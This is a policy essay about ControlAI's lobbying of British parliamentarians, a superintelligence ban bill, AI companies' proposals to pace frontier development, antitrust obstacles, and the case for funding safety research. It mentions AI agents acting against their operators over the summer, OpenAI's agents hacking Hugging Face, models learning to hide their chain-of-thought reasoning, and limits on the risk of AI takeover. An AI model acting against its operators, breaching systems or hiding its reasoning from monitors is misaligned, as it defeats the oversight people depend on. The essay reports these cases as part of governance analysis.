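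ControlAI has one employee in Germany, too. According to Miotti, the number of lawmakers briefed in Germany and Canada combined rose from about 50 to more than 100 in the first months of 2026. Across all countries, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March.

In the United States, ControlAI now reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but most of them were staff. In May, lgonza and the co-author counted 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. The equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees did all this, and briefing a good adviser can be a way to reach a senator. But briefing mostly staff is not the same as meeting 100 legislators, and the 48.5% rate applies only to Britain.

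ControlAI has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. An earlier count for Britain and the United States combined was 160,000 messages from about 30,000 people, or roughly five each, so the number of messages greatly overstates the number of concerned voters.

In the United States, ControlAI openly asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It refuses to support moratoriums on AI data centres because it says they do nothing about extinction. This narrow focus makes its demand easy to understand and helps it talk to both parties. It also means turning down allies who want to slow the industry for other reasons, whom PauseAI would consider a source of strength.

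### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political setting. They looked at how many people each campaign had recruited, how long that took, how many staff worked on Parliament and what advantages it started with. The last column below divides the number of people recruited by the time taken.

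| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters did | Per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement for binding AI regulation | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on the EU | 7.3 |
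| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Signed open letters | 1.4 |
| PSC Councillor Pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge on Palestine | 576 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Pledged their votes | – |
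| Results UK | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined all-party parliamentary groups | 0.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion | 9.8 |

The two authors conclude that ControlAI was "at or near the top" for speed. They disclose their conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and still belong to it, ControlAI commented on the draft, and many of the figures come from ControlAI. The authors published the comparison so that others could criticise it.

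In raw numbers, the Big Ask gained signatories faster than ControlAI, and the People's Pledge was almost as fast as ControlAI. Counting only MPs, the People's Pledge was more than twice as fast, because only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories sit in the Commons. The case for ControlAI depends on how hard its task was, which the authors rated themselves.

The authors have a good argument that ControlAI's task was harder because its subject was new. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had polls showing 61% support for a referendum before it launched, while ControlAI had to explain its subject from scratch. But a new subject also has advantages. In 2024 the parties had no settled line on superintelligence and few voters had strong feelings about it, so signing was unlikely to annoy anyone. The authors also rate the commitment ControlAI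 asked for as "high", which seems too high for a statement asking Labour to keep a manifesto promise.

One of their figures looks wrong. They say ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, while the Palestine campaign reached 6.8% of councillors. ControlAI had 125 signatories, so 8.9% implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is the size of the Commons and Lords combined. But 32 of the signatories sit in the devolved legislatures, which that total leaves out. Excluding those 32 gives 93 of 1,400, or 6.6%, slightly below the Palestine campaign.

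For a donor, the number of signatures per year of staff time matters more than speed. ControlAI's three advisers collected about 31 signatures for each year of full-time work. Zero Hour, which lgonza and the co-author consider the closest match, collected between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament. So ControlAI was about twice as fast as Zero Hour mainly because it had more staff. But Zero Hour had help from over 75,000 registered supporters, so ControlAI deserves credit for matching its efficiency without such a base.

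The authors also call ControlAI among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from superintelligence, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The table lists staff numbers and signatures, without budgets or any measure of how the campaigns changed the risk. The authors also picked well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so the table leaves out campaigns that collected signatures quickly and then achieved nothing.

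### Who gets to see ministers

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies were talking to the government. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters in official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 industry meetings, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

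According to the paper, this is not a like-for-like comparison, since the industry concentrates on ministers and ControlAI on ordinary members of Parliament. The paper also notes that ministers are supposed to meet businesses, and that 530 is a minimum because nobody has to disclose informal contacts or meetings with advisers. Another problem is that the figure of 530 covers more than 50 organisations, while the figure of one covers a single small organisation. The ratio of industry to non-industry voices at the lead department, 8.7 to 1, is a fairer measure and still very lopsided.

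They present these figures as a measure of what ControlAI is up against, but the figures also count against ControlAI's choice of targets. A British government with a majority decides which laws pass, and the industry has been lobbying people in government while ControlAI has mostly lobbied people outside it. ControlAI could answer that backbenchers are the ones willing to meet an unknown group, and that some of them will become ministers. So far, though, it seems to be winning support from politicians after they have been ministers, when they can say what they like, rather than before. According to Stan, 15 former ministers supported the letter to Andy Burnham in September 2026.

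### Debates and the "kill switch"

The first parliamentary results were debates. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government in the House of Lords what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks earlier, another peer had urged ministers to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain. An MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025), which suggests that PauseAI briefs lawmakers as well as organising crowds.

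The campaign moved from speeches to proposed legislation in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure or serious harm to national security. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including work on superintelligence.

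ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that the amendment would put a definition of superintelligence into law, possibly for the first time. The power itself is modest, since it would only let ministers stop something later, and only at data centres in the UK. Any MP can propose an amendment, so this one shows little more than that a dozen MPs agreed with it. The Commons had not considered it by early May. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, so nothing like the amendment had become law.

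### Sobel's bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which contained ControlAI's full demand. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK, with large fines or prison for violators, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. In his speech, Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Sanders and Casar brought their own bill to the US Congress the same month.

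The bill's key test for superintelligence, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, is whether a system could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities in charge. This is narrower than the American bill's test of matching human performance across many tasks, and would probably not restrict useful products. But it is hard to tell before a system is built whether it could overpower a government. The bill deals with this by monitoring and restricting "precursors", so its effect on AI companies would depend on what regulators counted as a precursor.

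Sobel is a backbencher, and his bill is a private member's bill, which means it comes from an individual MP instead of the government. Such bills rarely pass. The Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays in a session for them, according to the Hansard Society. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill no priority on those Fridays over bills that won a place by ballot. When debating time runs out, officials read out the titles of the remaining bills, and an MP can stop any of them by shouting "Object". The government can find time for a private member's bill it supports, but it had refused to support this one.

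Sobel had chosen 13 November for his bill's second reading, the first real debate on a bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, including 13 from the Conservative MP for Christchurch. Sobel's bill was not on the list, so MPs neither debated nor voted on it that day.

ControlAI can't have expected much else. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use such bills to raise awareness. This one did well as publicity because it gave more than 70 MPs and peers something specific to endorse. By May, 93 Westminster politicians had signed the milder statement. If most of the 70 came from that group, most of ControlAI's supporters were willing to go from backing regulation to backing an outright ban within a few months, which would be better evidence of conviction than the original signatures.

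### From signatures to law

Zero Hour is a discouraging precedent. Its Climate and Nature Bill has had the support of 192 MPs, about 30% of the Commons, and 54 peers. In 2025 members shouted "Object" when the bill came up, and the Commons put it off until 29 May 2026, according to the record on Westminster Brief. An earlier bill to regulate AI, from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, reached its third reading in the Lords in May 2024 and got no further. Of the campaigns compared, The Big Ask most clearly ended in the kind of law it wanted, and 64% of MPs had signed its motion.

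ControlAI has the support of about 7% of MPs. Three campaigns are too few to establish how many MPs a campaign needs, and the Big Ask had a coalition of over 100 organisations and some 200,000 letter-writers as well as signatures. But if ControlAI needed 412 MPs and kept adding about three a month, it would reach that number in late 2036. It will also lose supporters as MPs leave Parliament. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which protects it from one party's collapse but not from ordinary retirements and defeats.

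A better test is whether the government has done what the 125 signatories asked, and it has not. By October 2026, over two years after promising binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful AI, it had introduced none. It had taken powers to make rules on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a forthcoming bill on "regulation for growth" (UK Parliament). The governing party's manifesto already included what the signatories were asking for, so this should have been the easiest kind of law to get.

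The government's refusal is also hard to explain by an awareness gap, because British ministers know about the danger. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, and the state runs one of the world's leading institutes for testing AI. The day before Sobel's speech, the AI minister told Parliament how AI agents had acted against their operators' intentions over the summer (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). He also said that Britain should be a country that develops the most advanced AI. Miotti might reply that ministers have heard of the risk but don't believe it deeply enough. That could be right, but then a briefing is only a start, and something else (voters, PauseAI would say) must outweigh growth and the industry's five meetings a week.

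British politicians have moved somewhat in ControlAI's direction. In September the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*), which at least leaves room to persuade them. The Commons business committee went further in November, calling for new legislation and a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

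It is difficult to say how much of this ControlAI caused. Both the minister and the committee attributed their concern to the summer's incidents, which would have alarmed Parliament even without ControlAI. The group may have made MPs readier to respond, since by then dozens of them had heard the argument and a draft law was available. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it will chair the G20. Sobel had argued in July for using the G20 presidency in much the same way, and the 70 parliamentarians repeated the request in their letter to Burnham.

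## The case for asking only for the means to slow down

The British government rejected a ban on superintelligence, but the most modest demand, for the ability to slow AI later, has support inside the companies that a ban would hurt most. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that meeting this demand needn't hold back innovation much. They think governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

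Inspection methods and legal powers take time to develop, so there is reason to start early. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that without this groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Companies can also back the request while continuing to train new models.

### What the staff letter asks

Employees of rival AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Their statement came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

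The statement has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names from even this mild request, although some of their bosses had signed it.

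Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore good evidence of what company leaders will support in public, but weaker evidence that employees are pushing them.

The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. It also leaves out how capable AI would have to become before anyone used the tools, who would decide, and how long a slowdown would last. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Leo Gao of OpenAI apparently wants something close to one, since he wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines,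 wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

Like the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, the letter attracted a wide range of signatories partly by leaving the difficult questions unanswered. It goes further than that statement because its signatories ask for something a government could fund and build.

### Why companies won't stop alone

Anthropic had asked for much the same thing on 4 June. It thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company was worried because its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and the length of task that AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months.

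*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's demanding requirements for a pause. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic argued that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" and might help the least cautious companies catch up.

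A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put made-up numbers on this reasoning. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet, even for a company that considers a 20% chance of disaster appalling. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a company's opinion of itself and its rivals. Felstead points out that every leading company may believe it is more careful than the others, in which case all of them will conclude that they should continue.

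In September Amodei turned Anthropic's position into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
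- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*) reported that the four biggest AI companies had all, within nine hours, endorsed a slower pace. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Working with outside evaluators is the part of the plan that companies can carry out without anyone's permission, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but they could make a later agreement much easier to enforce, because a competitor has little reason to trust a company's own account of what it is training.

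Amodei also explained why he now wanted to slow down, though he had seen little sense in the 2023 call for a pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on safety.

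### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already described how companies might stop together. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other companies, which would stop work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it, and the companies would resume work once the models met agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

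This is much more specific than the staff letter of 2026, because one test result starts the pause and another ends it. It also shows why companies ask for protection from antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and courts usually treat such agreements as illegal without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

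Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal pact would carry the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence that an agreement exists.

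A safety defence might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

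By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan (2026)). Earlier that month, the legislators who wrote three state AI safety laws had sent a letter urging the companies to coordinate in this way (New York State Assembly (2026)), but a letter from state legislators gives no protection in federal court.

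Some critics of the industry think the companies want the waiver for other reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning the race.

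Congress could deal with both the legal problem and the suspicion by requiring companies to stop at certain levels of capability. Obeying the law would not be a conspiracy, and the companies would not be writing their own rules. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. This solution also means campaigners can't bypass Congress by working with cooperative companies, because the rules those companies want must come from Congress.

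### How Washington could slow AI

Shortly after the staff letter appeared, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worked out what such rules might look like. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options. The US government would start with the simplest and move to better but more difficult ones, with either quotas or a waiting period as the middle step.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
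| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve outside customers | They could stockpile training data for later, and engineers could still make models cheaper to run |
| Computing quotas | Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Waiting period | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
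| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level | Estimates are subjective, and companies or a hostile government could put pressure on the assessors |

Regulators enforcing the quotas would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, so companies could pass off the second as the first. PauseAI's critics also worry about this. To discourage it, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety quota. A company that used the quota to improve its models would then do all the work and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies may also keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

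The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, limiting the risk of an irreversible AI takeover to about 1% per company per month. It hopes this would cut the total risk from 75% to about 40%, which is still alarming. With three companies, a 1% monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 42% over 18 months, the length of a full-speed race in the example. If the rules stretched the same development over 30 months, the total would be about 60%. A monthly limit would therefore have to get stricter as development slowed, or the extra time could increase the total risk.

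Companies worry that American rules would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates America's lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and algorithms. Slower American progress would also leave less to steal while companies improved their security. So Washington could gain at most about a year by acting alone. Anthropic's June conditions require companies in several countries to stop, which rules out a full pause by American companies alone but not the smaller steps in Amodei's plan.

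The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. The staff letter's signatories, by contrast, wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI. If the AI Futures Project is right, missing tools are a poor reason for Washington to do nothing at home, even though they make an immediate, verified global pause unlikely.

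Waiting is also risky, since the government may change its mind, or people may not agree that the moment has come until AI has passed it. The group has since become less patient. In the summer its members disagreed about whether to start slowing AI aggressively at once. By December, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) was recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by talks with China.

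### Six weeks, or two to three days

In November, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

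Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long a delay each measure would cause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives separate estimates for the waiting periods.

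| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months later; 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

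The six-week delay gains so little time because research continues during it. When the training run starts in January, it can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned by then. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but even several times its estimate of 2–3 days would be very short. The two sets of estimates for the waiting periods are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. If that model is wrong about how quickly AI can speed up AI research, all of these estimates are wrong.

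Still, the gap between Amodei's goal and his measures is too large to attribute to the model. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The longest waiting period he has proposed would add less than half a year, and only if every company observed it. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h near a cliff in thick fog. After reading the second essay, he decided that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

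The 2–3 days are a fair measure of how much Anthropic slowed AI, but not of whether the delay was worthwhile. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it will have reduced a serious risk without changing any forecast date. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it will. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

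Investors didn't seem to regard the restraint as expensive. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, had argued that a company serious about slowing self-improving AI should stop using its own top model for frontier research while giving everyone else access to it. That would mean giving up its lead, and Anthropic's 14 days fall far short of that. Howard himself doesn't want AI slowed, and his plan would be a poor way to slow the whole field because it would let competitors overtake the leader.

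### Anthropic's critics and its replies

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic raised over $81 billion in its initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety and a group of well-known academics and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories.

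The statement's signatories agree about Anthropic but about little else. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for AI to go faster. The statement therefore adds little to the case for a pause. Its most useful charge for judging the company is that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Four months later, Anthropic was offering to pause if its competitors did.

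Doubts about Anthropic's motives also reached China, whose cooperation the company's plan depends on. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) highlighted reports that, only days before publishing its June essay, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares.

Amodei's November essay defends Anthropic's strategy of trying to create a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to win customers and staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. He admits that staying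 ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy is not worth that acceleration, because competitors copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to quit. Amodei's story about recruits gives this appeal some force, since companies that change their practices to attract people should also notice when people leave. But if only the most cautious employees go, those who remain will be less likely to object to a dangerous training run or report one. An organised departure with a public demand would put more pressure on a company than the same number of quiet resignations.

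A week later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

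In his November essay, Amodei takes a tougher line on all three points. He calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license. He would let the government use an administrative process with clear rules to block the release or internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This change is the best evidence so far that criticism can shift the position of a company that already says it wants to slow down. Anthropic has not yet published a bill based on the new principles, and the bill's strength would depend on details such as who must prove that a model is dangerous.

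## The case for funding safety research instead

Amodei wants to slow AI so that researchers have more time to make it safe. Others who share his concern about safety would rather fund the research directly, because a grant doesn't require an act of Congress or a treaty with China.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to make roughly $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, according to its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It wants better monitoring of models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering), more outside auditors, and technology for checking that countries keep an agreement. A pause treaty would depend on that technology, so Coefficient evidently sees research and restraint as compatible. EA Funds, which launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, also prioritizes technical safety and governance. Neither funder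 explains why it prefers this work to building a mass movement.

Both funders think something other than money is in short supply. Coefficient lacks people to vet grants, and says that each one it doesn't hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. EA Funds thinks the field has too few organisations that can hire people and run projects. These shortages make the case for another research donation weaker than it looks, but don't defeat it. One commenter on Coefficient's post named five groups that could make good use of an extra $10 million. Coefficient replied that a good group may have a funding gap because it wants other funders too, because the extra work falls below Coefficient's bar, or because nobody has had time to assess it. An outside donor can do a lot of good by funding work that Coefficient hasn't had time to assess, but probably much less by funding work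 it has rejected.

PauseAI calls movement-building badly neglected, and it is when compared with $1 billion a year. A funder told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that neglect isn't enough to justify a grant, since people may neglect a problem because it is hard to make progress on. The funder also looks for a credible plan and people with the right expertise. But EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing, and counts on an occasional big success to make up for the rest. A donor who accepts those odds for research can't consistently reject a campaign just because it will probably fail.

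### Useful with or without a pause

Better methods of controlling AI will be people's main protection if governments never agree to stop developing it. Research would still be needed if they did agree, because someone would have to work out how to restart safely. The halts that PauseAI and FLI want both depend on developers learning to build AI safely.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* says the world needs to be able to develop new AI safely, estimate how dangerous it is, and hold it back when necessary. A pause provides only the last of these. Safety research also helps with the timing of a pause, because a company needs to know how safe its models are before it can decide sensibly whether to stop. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a plan for a responsible company in the lead, makes the decision to pause depend strongly on the state of safety work.

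A pause without research would therefore mostly postpone the danger. Campaigners can accept this and still want the pause, since postponing extinction is worth a great deal. They also argue that research without a pause may not finish in time. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* wrote that capabilities are so far ahead of alignment that researchers probably won't catch up, "even with a lot more resources". A PauseAI campaigner went further in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, expecting meaningful technical safety work to come only after a pause.

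How much time researchers need depends on how hard alignment is, and people who have worked on it for years disagree about that. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog argues that existing methods can probably align early human-level systems without a deep breakthrough, at least under ideal circumstances, but it does not offer a reliable way to predict whether a particular attempt will work. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. Bensinger and several colleagues at MIRI are far more pessimistic, and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's technical understanding (*The Problem*, 2025).

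Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks good if its approach can solve the safety problems, but that everyone's prospects look grim if the problems go well beyond it. The value of a donation to safety research also depends on how hard the problems are. If ordinary engineering is nearly enough, giving more money to applied research is an excellent choice. If MIRI is right, an extra year of research at the present pace will achieve little, and donors should instead fund efforts to slow AI development. The good behaviour of current models can't show which view is right, because the pessimists are worried about models that don't exist yet.

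Supporters of fast development also argue that a pause would slow safety research, because researchers learn more about dangerous AI from more capable models, and those models can do some of the alignment research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument but rejects racing. The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. If Amodei is right about current models, researchers would have plenty to study even if development stopped tomorrow. They would still lose the help of more capable models, though trusting such models to do alignment work is part of the problem.

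### Convincing a few companies

Research has a practical advantage over campaigning because a few companies can adopt a new safety method without asking voters. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, sorts plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI by how much political will they need, and gives very different amounts of time for each.

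| Plan | Who has to act | Time gained for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Several governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | No set period; limited computing power |

Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into the plans that need little political will. A safety team with a small budget can start using a cheap monitoring method right away, even if Congress does nothing. Amodei's "race to the top" also relies on companies adopting safety practices voluntarily. In an October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei listed measures that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially, including its strong safeguards against biological weapons.

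*The current bottleneck is political will* argues instead that governments must now enforce basic safety practices that researchers proposed long ago. It notes that Anthropic has repeatedly trained models against their own chain of thought by accident, although safety researchers have long warned that this can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Few companies report incidents, and the public knows little about how they align their models.

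OpenAI's record supports this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that the company promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but reportedly never delivered it, and disbanded the team in 2024. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

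Companies use safety research, and Anthropic's biological safeguards suggest that they will sometimes make sacrifices to do so. But the promises they broke would have used scarce computing power or forced them to stop. Donors relying on voluntary adoption should therefore favour methods that need little computing power and don't delay a release. A method that takes six months per model might need a law to make companies use it, even if it worked perfectly.

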